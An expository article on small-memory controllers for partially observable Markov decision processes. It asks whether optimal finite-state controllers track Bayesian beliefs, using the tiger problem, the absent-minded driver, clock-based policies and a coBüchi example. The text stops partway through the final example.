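# Optimal small-memory controllers that do not track beliefs

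## Controllers, beliefs and three ways to compare them

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of its world. The usual example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot does not know which corridor it is in because its observations depend only loosely on its position, but the reward for each action depends on that position. The model comes from operations research, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it in the 1990s for planning under uncertainty.

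The theory has a general recipe for acting well in such a world. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the hidden states, updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation, and chooses its next action based only on that distribution. The exact belief is the distribution that follows from the whole history of actions and observations. The recipe assumes that the agent can store a distribution, but a device with five memory states cannot store the list of real numbers this requires.

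Whether the best small-memory controller stores a rough version of the exact belief is an open question that has to be settled case by case. It is natural to expect that it does. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states the general form of this expectation, that memory mechanisms approximate the belief as well as capacity and data allow. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) builds a theory on it, in which the distance between the true belief and its finite-memory approximation limits the loss in performance. But Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, point out that many methods search directly among small controllers, and that the resulting memory states hold whatever the search found useful, which need not be related to the belief. Answering the question requires exact definitions of controllers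 and beliefs, and some care about what counts as a match between them.

### The exact belief

A POMDP has finite sets of hidden states, actions and observations, along with three functions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in hidden state $s$ leads to hidden state $s'$. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

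If the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, the factor in front reweights each hidden state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A row of four squares illustrates the rule. The third square is a goal, the other three look identical, and the agent starts in one of those three with equal probability. If moves never fail and the agent steps right without seeing the goal, it cannot have started in the second square, so it is now in the second or the fourth with probability one half each. If it steps right again and still sees no goal, it must be in the fourth. This example comes from *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra,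 Kaelbling and Littman, and the best plan is right, right, left, stopping when the goal appears. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), makes each move go the wrong way with probability 0.1. The belief over the four squares is then (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450) after one unsuccessful step to the right and (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736) after two. The agent never becomes certain, and more unsuccessful steps produce beliefs it has not held before.

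The belief is enough for choosing actions because, once the agent knows it exactly, the details of past actions and observations add no information about the current hidden state. The belief also determines the expected reward of each action, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, the probability of each next observation and, through Bayes' rule, the belief that would follow. It can therefore be treated as the state of an ordinary, fully observable decision process, and the best policy for that process is the best policy for the original problem. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, credit the result to a 1965 paper by Åström. Other summaries of the history can also be enough. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call a summary an information state if the reward and the summary's own next value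 can be predicted from it as well as from the full history.

The exact belief depends on what the agent did and saw, not on the rule it used to choose its actions. Two agents with the same history therefore hold the same exact belief, even if their plans differ.

### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller replaces the belief with a small internal memory. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a deterministic controller as a set of memory states and three functions. An output function assigns an action to each memory state, a transition function gives the next memory state from the current one and the observation, and a third function picks the starting memory state from the initial belief. A policy graph is the same controller drawn as a diagram, with memory states as nodes and observations as labels on the arrows.

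A stochastic controller uses three probability distributions, which Toussaint, Charlin and Poupart (2012), in *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization*, write as $p_n$ for the starting memory state, $p_{a\mid n}$ for the action in memory state $n$, and $p_{n'\mid n o'}$ for the next memory state after observation $o'$. Randomising can help an agent with little memory, though not one that remembers everything. The intuition, from Bernstein and colleagues, is that an agent that forgets can get stuck in a harmful loop, and a random choice can get it out.

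The memory budget is the number of memory states allowed. Kutay and colleagues measure it in bits, where $B$ bits allow $2^B$ memory states. Budgets from different papers are not always directly comparable, because papers let the action depend on different things. In the definition above, the action depends only on the memory state. Kutay and colleagues also let it depend on the latest observation without counting that observation toward the budget, and so do Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013) in *My Brain is Full*. Lusena and colleagues also note that a policy with $k$ memory states can be viewed as a memoryless policy in a larger problem whose states are pairs of a hidden state and a memory state.

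### The tiger problem

In one well-known small problem, the memory states of the best controller do match beliefs, and it is a good baseline for what follows. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the reward door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and produces a growl from the left or the right. The growl comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues.

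Growls from opposite sides cancel exactly in Bayes' rule because they are equally reliable. The belief therefore depends only on the lead, which is how many more growls have come from one side than from the other. With a lead of $k$, the probability that the tiger is on the side with more growls is $0.85^k/(0.85^k+0.15^k)$.

| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on the leading side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
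|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The expected reward for opening a door first becomes positive at a lead of two. Waiting for a lead of three adds 2.7 to that reward, but the extra listening carries a penalty. An agent that opens at two listens about 2.7 times per round on average, and one that opens at three listens about 4.2 times. Over many rounds, opening at two earns 1.08 per time step and opening at three earns 0.98. Discounting widens the difference. With a discount factor of 0.75, as in the worked example included in the R package *pomdp*, opening at two is worth 1.93 from the start and opening at three only 0.60.

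The exact algorithms also found a policy that opens a door at a lead of two. Cassandra and colleagues computed a policy graph with five nodes, one for each memory state. The agent starts at the middle node, which stands for equal numbers of growls from each side, and listens. A growl from one side moves it one node toward that side, where it listens again, and a growl from the other side moves it back. A lead of two growls takes it to an end node, where it opens the opposite door. Whatever it then observes, it returns to the middle.

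This controller does no rounding, because each of its five memory states corresponds to one exact belief, a probability of 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. Five states are enough because the order of the growls is irrelevant, so a huge number of histories produce the same lead. The agent also acts before the lead can pass two, so larger leads never occur. The amount of memory needed is sensitive to the problem's parameters. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, they found that the agent should wait for a lead of five, which takes a counter with eleven memory states. They add that the size of the problem does not bound the size of the best policy graph.

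The number of memory states here also depends on convention. If the action may depend on the latest growl as well as the memory state, the agent only needs to store the lead before that growl, so four memory states are enough instead of five. Three of them store leads of minus one, zero and one, and the fourth records that the last action opened a door, which makes the next observation uninformative.

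### Why memory states own regions of beliefs when memory is free

The tiger counter is unusual because each of its memory states corresponds to one belief. But every controller that is optimal without a memory limit has a looser link between memory states and beliefs, which is easiest to see with a short horizon.

With one decision left, the agent should open the right-hand door if the probability of a tiger on the left is above 0.90, open the left-hand door if it is below 0.10, and listen in between. With two decisions left, it should listen first whatever it believes, since opening a door now would leave it ignorant for the last step. What it should do next depends on its belief as well as on what it hears, and there are five best plans, one for each of five intervals of belief. If the probability of a tiger on the left is between 0.61 and 0.98, the agent listens, then opens the right-hand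 door if it hears a growl from the left and listens again otherwise. Above 0.98, it listens and then opens the right-hand door whatever it hears, because even a growl from the right would leave the probability above 0.90. Between 0.39 and 0.61, it listens twice, because no single growl can move the probability above 0.90 or below 0.10. The other two plans, for probabilities below 0.39, are mirror images of the first two.

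The general case works in the same way. Start a deterministic controller in memory state $m$ while the hidden state is $s$, and let $v_m(s)$ be the discounted reward it then earns on average. These numbers solve a set of linear equations,

$$v_m(s) = R(s,a_m) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} T(s,a_m,s')\,O(s',a_m,o)\,v_{m'}(s'),$$

where $a_m$ is the action in $m$ and $m'$ is the memory state that follows $m$ after observation $o$. An agent with belief $b$ that starts the controller in $m$ expects $\sum_s b(s)v_m(s)$. As a function of $b$ this is a flat surface, one for each memory state. An agent free to choose its starting memory state takes the highest surface at its belief, and the beliefs for which a given surface is the highest form a region with flat sides. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives the finite-horizon form of the result, which is due to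 Sondik: the space of beliefs splits into finitely many convex pieces with one optimal action in each.

Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, turned this correspondence into an algorithm. It computes which surfaces could raise the value at some belief, then adds or changes memory states to match. When no surface can raise the value at any belief, the controller is optimal. The algorithm may never reach that point, because some POMDPs have no optimal controller with finitely many memory states. Hansen observes in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* that such a controller exists whenever the optimal value function is made of finitely many flat pieces. Running the finished controller requires only a pointer to the current memory state, not a belief.

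Such a controller cannot use a memory state outside that state's region. To see why, suppose the controller does as well as any policy from a given starting belief. Take a history that it can produce, ending in exact belief $b$ and memory state $m$. If some other policy earned more from $b$ than continuing from $m$, an agent with unrestricted memory could follow the controller up to this history, switch to the better policy, and earn more overall, which contradicts the assumption. So continuing from $m$ is optimal at $b$ and at every other belief with which $m$ occurs, and these beliefs all lie in one convex region.

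The argument relies on unrestricted memory only when it switches to a better continuation. Under a memory budget, switching after one particular history may require distinguishing it from others that end in the same memory state, and the controller may have no spare memory state for this. Any change to what the controller does in $m$ applies to all the histories that lead there. The best controller with a small budget can therefore use a memory state at beliefs for which its continuation is poor, as long as doing so improves average performance. Nothing guarantees that such a controller's memory states correspond to regions of belief, so the correspondence has to be checked.

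Even with unlimited memory, a memory state can correspond to a region of beliefs without recording a particular belief. Cassandra and colleagues give the example of a four-by-four grid whose squares all look alike except for the goal in the lower right corner. The optimal policy graph has two memory states, "down" and "right", and the agent alternates between them until it reaches the goal. If moves never fail and the agent may start anywhere but the goal, it could be in any of fifteen squares when it first enters "down", eight the second time and three the third. The "down" state therefore corresponds to a set of beliefs for which moving down is optimal, but does not record which of them the agent should hold.

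The amount of memory needed also depends on the starting belief. On the cheese grid, a test problem, Hansen's policy iteration needed fourteen memory states to be optimal from every starting belief, but five are enough if the agent begins with all positions equally likely.

### The function test

The simplest way to compare a controller with the exact belief is to check whether the same belief always occurs with the same memory state. If it does, the memory state is a function of the belief. The tiger counter passes this function test, and so does the grid controller if it returns to "down" whenever the agent reaches the goal.

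A controller can fail to track beliefs for uninteresting reasons. Suppose the agent restarts in a random square after reaching the goal, and the controller ignores this and keeps alternating. The grid is symmetric about its diagonal, so moving right first is as good as moving down first, and this controller is also optimal. But the same fresh-start belief now goes with "down" after some rounds and "right" after others. A stochastic controller also fails if it chooses randomly between two memory states. Failures are more interesting when the memory state carries something useful that the exact belief does not contain, such as a clock.

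A pass can be less informative than any of these failures. If a deterministic controller starts in a known memory state with a known belief, the history determines its memory state at every moment. When no two histories lead to the same belief, the belief determines the history and therefore the memory state, whatever the controller does.

A small change to the tiger problem produces this situation. The tiger now moves to the other door with probability 0.2 before each growl, and the game ends when the agent opens a door. The probability that the tiger is on the left is at least 0.586 after any growl from the left and at most 0.414 after any growl from the right, so the belief determines the last growl. Undoing the last step of Bayes' rule gives the previous belief, which determines the growl before that, and so on back to the even belief at the start. The belief is never even again after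 the start, so every sequence of growls produces a different belief.

Consider a controller with two memory states that records only whether the number of growls from the left is odd or even. This is useless information about the tiger, but the controller passes the function test, though with an erratic function. After four growls from the left, the belief in a tiger on the left is 0.949. If the first of the four had come from the right, it would be 0.942. The two beliefs call for the same behaviour but go with opposite memory states.

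So passing the test is informative only when many histories lead to the same belief, as in the ordinary tiger problem, because there is almost nothing to check when beliefs rarely repeat.

### The rounding test

The rounding test is closer to what people usually mean by a rough belief. A controller passes if one could have built it by dividing the space of beliefs into regions, picking one representative belief for each region, applying Bayes' rule to the representatives and choosing good actions for them.

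Kutay and colleagues' design, RECAP, is a controller of this kind by construction. Each memory state stands for a stored belief about the hidden state before the next observation. When the observation arrives, the controller corrects the stored belief by Bayes' rule and picks an action for the corrected belief. It then predicts one step ahead with the transition probabilities and compresses the prediction to one of the stored beliefs. The controller cannot recover information lost in the compression, because the next round starts from the stored belief rather than the exact one.

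Because of that loss, a controller can pass the rounding test and fail the function test. Suppose an agent in the ordinary tiger problem must hear several growls before the doors unlock, and its counter cannot go above a lead of two. The counter is a valid rounding scheme because its top memory state covers every lead of two or more, with 0.97 as the representative belief. If three growls come from the left and then one from the right, the counter rises to two, stays there on the third growl, and drops to one on the fourth. If the same four growls arrive in the order left, right, left, left, the counter ends at two. The true lead is two in both cases, so the agent ends in different memory states for the same exact belief.

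The rounding test also has a loophole if a region may be any set of beliefs, because one can then usually draw the regions after the fact to reproduce whatever moves the controller makes. One chooses a representative belief for each memory state, computes the updated belief after each observation, and puts it in the region of the memory state the controller moves to. This works as long as the updated beliefs are all different.

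If the regions can be arbitrary, even the controller that tracks odd and even passes the test, provided it only ever listens. Give "even" the representative 0.5 and "odd" the representative 0.45; listening is sensible at both. A growl from the left turns them into 0.850 and 0.834, and a growl from the right turns them into 0.150 and 0.135. The regions must then assign 0.850 and 0.135 to "odd", and 0.834 and 0.150 to "even". Because such an assignment is not rounding in any ordinary sense, the test needs coherent regions, for instance convex ones like Sondik's, or regions that gather the beliefs nearest to each representative. From here on, a controller passes only if it does so with regions of this sort.

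### The conditional test

Both tests so far start from the exact belief, which the agent with small memory does not have. We can also start from the controller's current memory state $m$, which the agent does have, and compute how likely each hidden state is given $m$.

The question always has an answer. Toussaint and colleagues compute the ingredients with a forward recursion: begin with the joint probability of each memory state and hidden state at the start, push it through one step of the controller and the world, and repeat. Dividing by the total probability of $m$ gives $P(s \mid m)$. A stationary controller can be in $m$ at many different times, so one has to average over time steps, and for a discounted problem the natural weight for step $t$ is proportional to $\gamma^t$. The outcome is a mixture of the exact beliefs of all the histories that end in $m$:

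$$P(s \mid m) = \sum_h P(h \mid m)\,b_h(s).$$

*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same construction for language-model agents that compress their history into a written summary, and explicitly makes no claim that the summary is sufficient.

Every memory state that a controller ever enters has such a distribution, even if the controller ignores its observations. This follows from probability theory, so it is not evidence that the controller tracks anything. Unlike the exact belief, the distribution also depends on the policy. Changing what the controller does in one memory state changes which histories lead to the other memory states, and therefore changes their distributions.

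The conditional test therefore requires more than the existence of $P(s \mid m)$. The controller must also act, and choose its next memory state, as someone who knew only $P(s \mid m)$ would recommend. The tiger counter passes because its $P(s \mid m)$ coincides with the exact belief, but a bad controller can pass too. One such controller has five memory states arranged in a ring, listens in each, and moves to the next regardless of the growl. In every memory state the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so listening beats opening by 44 points. All five memory states lead to the same future, so no choice of next state is better than the ring's. At a discount factor of 0.75 this controller is worth −4, against 1.93 for the counter with the same number of memory states.

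Optimal stochastic controllers pass the test almost automatically. Let $Q_m(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and memory state $m$, then following the controller unchanged. If the probability of $a$ in $m$ rises slightly, the controller's value changes in proportion to $\sum_s P(s \mid m)\,Q_m(s,a)$, with $P(s \mid m)$ weighted by the discount as above. At an optimum, no shift of probability from one action to another can help, so every action the controller uses in $m$ must have the highest such sum. Each is therefore a best action given $P(s \mid m)$. The same reasoning applies to the choice of the next memory state. Toussaint and colleagues weight actions by the same kind of sum when they improve a controller step by step. Their method can stop at a controller that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

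The significance of passing depends on how the imagined reasoner values the future. If the reasoner assumes that the controller will keep running unchanged, every controller that is optimal among stochastic controllers passes, and only one that is optimal just among deterministic controllers has a real chance of failing. A stricter reasoner would treat $P(s \mid m)$ as an ordinary belief and plan from it as if memory were unlimited from now on. The tiger counter also passes this stricter test, but the ring fails because an agent planning afresh from even odds would plan to remember the next growl.

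## One memory state: when the best rule is to randomise

A controller with one memory state remembers nothing. If it also observes nothing useful, it can only take the same action at every step or choose among several actions with fixed probabilities. Since there is no choice about what to store, its performance depends only on its rule for acting.

### A coin that beats every fixed action

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, gave an example with two hidden states, A and B. Action 1 always leads to B and action 2 always leads to A. The agent gains 1 when the hidden state changes and loses 1 when it stays the same, and it cannot tell from its observations which state it is in. Suppose it starts in A or B with equal probability and the discount factor is 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth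 10 if it starts now and 9 if it starts one step later.

Let the agent choose action 1 with probability $p$ at every step. Its first reward averages zero whatever $p$ is, because the starting state is even. After that, the hidden state changes exactly when two successive choices differ, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. The expected reward at each later step is therefore

$$2p(1-p) - \bigl(1-2p(1-p)\bigr) = -(1-2p)^2,$$

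and the whole run is worth $-9(1-2p)^2$. An agent that always takes the same action earns −9, because after the first step it never changes state again. A fair coin earns 0, and no other odds do as well.

With two memory states the agent can alternate between the actions. It earns 0 on average at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 9. Unlimited memory cannot improve on this, because no action averages more than 0 when the starting states are equally likely, and no later reward exceeds 1. Singh and colleagues let the payoffs be $R$ and $-R$ instead of 1 and −1. As $R$ grows, the amount by which the coin outperforms the fixed action grows without limit, and so does the amount by which alternation outperforms the coin.

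An agent that remembers its actions starts with an even belief and knows the hidden state after the first step, so its exact belief from then on puts probability 1 on either A or B. A controller with one memory state pairs all three beliefs with that state, so it passes the function test vacuously, whatever rule it follows. Rounding does not help to choose a rule either. If the even belief represents the other two, both actions look equally good, and so do the rules worth −9 and 0.

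### The absent-minded driver

The same effect is known in game theory from a problem that *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) called the paradox of the absent-minded driver. A driver going home from a bar must leave the highway at the second exit. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

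A driver who continues with probability $p$ at each intersection gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and passes both exits with probability $p^2$. The expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2 = 4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing earns 1, always exiting earns 0, and a fair coin earns 1.25. A driver who could count to two would earn 4.

Full recall triples the payoff. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives an upper bound on this factor for one-player problems without chance events. If the forgetful player can reach the best ending with probability p, recall multiplies the payoff by at most 1/p. A fair coin gets the driver home with probability 1/4, so recall could at most have quadrupled the payoff.

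Randomising helps here because the same decision comes up twice in one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result by Isbell, that if no decision point can recur within a run, some deterministic rule does at least as well as any random one. The expected payoff is then a weighted average of the actions' payoffs at each decision point, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. When a decision point recurs, the expected payoff includes higher powers of $p$, as in $4p-3p^2$, and the best $p$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

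The best odds need not be even. Sinha and Mahajan describe a blind problem with hidden states 0, 1 and 2, in which the agent starts in state 0 and receives no observations. One action gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2 depending on the hidden state, and the other gives −0.5 in every state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best rule for one memory state picks the second action with probability about 0.39. Always picking it would give a total discounted reward of −5. Both this 0.39 and the driver's 2/3 are probabilities of choosing an action, not degrees of belief. They determine how often the agent passes through each hidden state, and the best odds produce the mix with the highest total reward.

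### Second thoughts at the intersection

The driver's plan looks different once the trip is under way. Under the best rule, the driver reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so a driver who reaches an intersection should assign probability 0.6 to it being the first and 0.4 to it being the second. These are the probabilities of the hidden states given the memory state, as in the conditional test.

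Suppose the driver now reconsiders $p$ for this intersection and any later one. The expected payoff is $0.6(4p-3p^2)+0.4(4-3p)$, which is highest at $p=1/3$, so the driver would abandon the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. The only rule the driver would keep after reconsidering in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Calculated at the bar, the expected payoff of that rule is about 1.19, less than that of the original plan.

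Suppose instead that the driver reconsiders only the present action and treats the probabilities at the other intersection as fixed. Exiting now earns $0.4\times 4 = 1.6$ on average. Continuing earns an average of 2 if this is the first intersection and 1 if it is the second, so its overall average is $0.6\times 2 + 0.4\times 1 = 1.6$. The two actions earn the same, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein show that reconsidering only the present action never gives the driver a reason to abandon an optimal rule.

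In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver faces different considerations at the bar and on the road, but deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection controls only the action there. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a survey of the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer that this assumption is plausible but not the only reasonable one. The dispute matters less for a controller, because its designer chooses the rule before the run starts.

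A rule can pass the limited review, the weaker version of the conditional test, without being optimal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that a rule that passes this review, which considers only one-time changes, satisfies only the first-order conditions for a maximum, much as a flat point on a curve need not be its peak. Finding the best rule means maximising a polynomial in the action probabilities, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In their experiments on 61 problems, a commercial solver that guarantees the true maximum finished only on tiny instances. Faster methods found rules that pass the limited review, but without a guarantee that these were the best.

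### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

An agent that tracks the exact belief can find its best policy by dynamic programming. It computes the value of each belief from the reward of an action now and the value of the belief that follows. The same method works for any information state. Writing $h_t$ for the history and $m_t$ for the memory state at step $t$, Sinha and Mahajan require two things of an information state:

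$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t,a_t] = r(m_t,a_t), \qquad \Pr(m_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\Pr(m_{t+1}\mid m_t,a_t).$$

An agent with a single memory state can predict its next memory state perfectly, because that state never changes, but it cannot predict the reward. In the two-state example, action 2 gives a reward of 1 if the agent has just taken action 1 and −1 if it has just taken action 2.

Using the average reward for each action does not repair the method, because dynamic programming then alternates forever between the two actions. Suppose the current rule is always to take action 1. With discounting, the first step has a tenth of the total weight and the later steps have the rest. The hidden state is B half the time at the first step and always afterwards, so the probability of B given the memory state is 0.95. The average reward is then 0.9 for action 2 and −0.9 for action 1. Both actions lead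 back to the same memory state, so dynamic programming switches to action 2. But an agent that always takes action 2 is in A with probability 0.95, so the same calculation switches back to action 1.

It fails because changing the rule changes the distribution used to evaluate the rule. The best deterministic rule therefore fails the conditional test. Choosing the action by a coin flip passes because it keeps the hidden states equally likely, which makes the two actions equally good.

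Learning algorithms run into the same difficulty. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, on a problem with six hidden states and two observations. The agent could use its latest observation and a clock that alternated between two phases. The best rule of this kind had a value of 6.793. Q-learning found it when the agent explored with one set of action probabilities. With two other sets, it settled on rules with values of 1.064 and 0.532, because the way the agent explored changed which hidden states produced each observation.

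Sinha and Mahajan describe the underlying problem as decentralised control, even though there is only one decision maker. At step five, the agent knows only what the memory state records about what it saw and did at step four. The agent at different steps is therefore like a team whose members share a goal but have different information. The best action for one member depends on what the others do, and they cannot consult each other during the run.

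The driver's two selves could do better if they had different instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a version by Gilboa in which two separate agents are equally likely to arrive at the first intersection. If one always exits and the other always continues, the average payoff is 2, since they get home whenever the one who continues arrives first. A single driver with one memory state cannot do this, because both selves must follow the same rule.

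A problem with hidden states may have no single rule that is best from every starting state. When the state is fully visible, such a rule always exists, and dynamic programming relies on this. Singh and colleagues constructed a problem in which two hidden states produce the same observation but require opposite actions, so any change to the rule that helps from one state hurts from the other. Comparing rules therefore requires deciding how much weight to give each starting state.

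### Planning from the designer's side

Dynamic programming works again if the designer of the controller does the planning. The designer does not watch the run and must choose all the rules in advance. Sinha and Mahajan let the designer choose a new rule for each step, while the way the memory updates stays fixed. The designer keeps track of

$$\xi_t(s,m)=\Pr(\text{hidden state } s \text{ and memory state } m \text{ at step } t).$$

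Given this joint distribution and a rule $\pi$ for the present step, the designer can calculate the expected reward $r(\xi,\pi)$ and the next joint distribution $\phi(\xi,\pi)$. Both follow from the model without any observation from the run. The joint distribution is therefore an information state for the designer, and the best value satisfies

$$V(\xi)=\max_\pi\bigl\{r(\xi,\pi)+\gamma V(\phi(\xi,\pi))\bigr\}.$$

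Solving this equation gives a list of rules, one for each step. The agent needs the list, its memory state and the current step number. It never has to compute or store $\xi$.

The two-state example has only one memory state, so the designer need only track the probability $x$ that the hidden state is B. Action 1 pays $1-2x$ on average and makes $x$ equal to 1. Action 2 pays $2x-1$ and makes $x$ equal to 0. From either certain state, alternating is worth 10, which gives

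$$V(x)=\max(10-2x,\;8+2x).$$

The graph of $V$ is V-shaped, with a minimum of 9 at $x=1/2$. If the designer starts there and prescribes a coin for the first step only, the first reward still averages zero and $x$ stays at 1/2, so the rest of the run is worth $0.9\times 9=8.1$. Prescribing either action for certain leads to a known state and is worth $0.9\times 10=9$. With a clock, the coin that was the best fixed rule does worse than either action, because it leaves the designer less certain of the hidden state at the next step.

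The same reasoning works in general. Sinha and Mahajan show that $V$ is convex, so the value of a mixture of two distributions is never more than the average of their values. The reward and the next distribution are linear in the action probabilities, so the quantity the designer maximises is also convex in those probabilities. A convex function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners here are the deterministic rules. An agent with a free clock therefore never needs to randomise its actions. Isbell's result supports the same conclusion, since no decision point can recur if each one has its own step number.

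This depends on being able to change the rule at every step. If the designer must use one rule throughout, the choice at the first step also fixes the rule for every later step, and the equation above no longer applies. For that case, Sinha and Mahajan recommend searching among fixed rules by gradual improvement, which can end at a rule that is only locally best.

### Whether a clock counts as memory

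Access to a clock can greatly increase an agent's reward even where randomising barely helps. Sinha and Mahajan show this with an endless chain of positions numbered from 1. Action 0 is correct in positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, where the gaps grow by one each time, and action 1 is correct everywhere else. A correct action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward one position. A wrong action earns a reward of −1 and sends it back to position 1. The agent sees only whether its position is odd or even.

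There are four fixed deterministic rules that use only this observation. Taking action 1 in odd positions fails at once and for ever. Taking action 0 in odd positions and action 1 in even ones fails at position 2, so the rewards alternate between 1 and −1. The best rule is to take action 0 everywhere. The agent then succeeds in positions 1 and 2, fails in position 3 and starts again, which is worth

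$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9 this is 4.022. An agent that knows the step number can follow the correct sequence of actions, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10. Sinha and colleagues also searched over random rules and found almost no gain.

A clock that repeats can get close to 10 but not reach it, because the correct sequence never repeats. Sinha and colleagues tried every deterministic rule for clocks with up to ten phases and found these best values:

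| Odd number of phases | Best value | Even number of phases | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.02 | 2 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 7.48 | 4 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.81 | 6 | 7.48 |
| 7 | 9.34 | 8 | 8.49 |
| 9 | 9.61 | 10 | 8.81 |

More phases do not always help. A four-phase clock cannot reproduce a three-phase one, although a six-phase clock can. Clocks with an odd number of phases do well because the agent already sees whether its position is odd or even. Until a reset puts the agent out of step with the clock, a three-phase clock combined with this observation distinguishes six steps, while a two-phase clock adds no information.

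The best three-phase rule takes the wrong action in position 6, even though the clock phase and parity together identify that position exactly. The correct action would take the agent to position 8, where it would see the same phase and parity as in position 2, which needs the opposite action. The controller does not have enough memory to tell these two positions apart, so the agent would fail in position 8, return to position 1 in the wrong phase, and fail again before getting back in step with the clock. The rule that takes the correct action in position 6 is worth 7.03. Taking the wrong action there returns the agent to position 1 in the right phase and raises the value to 7.48.

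Sources disagree about whether such a clock is memory. Singh and colleagues do not count rules that change over time as memoryless, because the agent must remember how much time has passed. Sinha and colleagues call a changing rule fundamentally different from added memory, and use a T-shaped maze to support this. The agent starts at the foot of the T, where it sees whether the goal lies up or down at the far end. It then walks through a corridor of $2n$ identical squares to the junction. An agent that remembers only a window of recent observations and actions needs a window longer than $2n$ to choose the correct turn, but a clock with three phases is enough for any $n$.

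The clock works because the agent turns the goal's direction into a delay. If the goal is up, it sets off at once, and if the goal is down, it waits one step. In the corridor it moves for two steps out of every three and waits on the third. It therefore reaches the junction in a different phase depending on the goal's direction, and that phase determines which way it turns.

But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the window uses memory inefficiently. Two memory states, one for each goal, would also be enough for a corridor of any length. A repeating clock is itself a controller that steps through a ring of memory states whatever the agent observes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be described as adding the phase to the agent's memory. The clock should count as memory if the agent has to keep the time itself, but not if the environment displays it. When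 the agent keeps the time, a clock with $L$ phases uses $L$ memory states, and one that never repeats needs infinitely many.

The maze controller also fails the function test. An agent that remembers everything knows both the goal and its own square. When the goal is up, the clock-driven agent spends two steps in the second square, waiting on the first step and moving on the second. The exact belief is the same at both steps, but the clock phase and the action differ. The problem has no discounting, so the controller is optimal despite the wait. The phase preserves the goal's location by keeping the agent's movements in step with the clock, and the exact belief does not record that timing.

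## Two memory states that beat every rule based on the set of possible states

An agent that must succeed with probability 1 seems to have little use for exact probabilities, because any positive chance of failure rules out certain success. A natural replacement for the exact belief is the set of possible states, which contains every hidden state that has positive probability under that belief. A problem with $n$ hidden states has at most $2^n-1$ such sets, so a finite-state controller can always store the current one.

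Researchers who verify computer systems relied for years on rules based on the set of possible states, and many of them call this set "the belief". *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) gives an example in which no such rule succeeds, but a controller with two memory states succeeds with probability 1.

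### Six hidden states that look alike

The first move takes the agent to one of six hidden states with equal probability, whatever action it chooses. All six produce the same observation. From then on the agent has two actions, a and b, with these effects:

| Hidden state | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z, equally likely | X or Z, equally likely |
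| Y′ | X′ or Z′, equally likely | X′ or Z′, equally likely |

The agent aims to visit Y and Y′ only finitely often, so from some point on it must avoid them for good. An aim of this kind is called a coBüchi objective.

Under either action, each of the six states can be reached from some other state. If all six are possible before a move, all six are possible after it, so the set of possible states never changes. A rule based on this set must treat every step alike, so it can only always play a, always play b, or choose between them with fixed odds.

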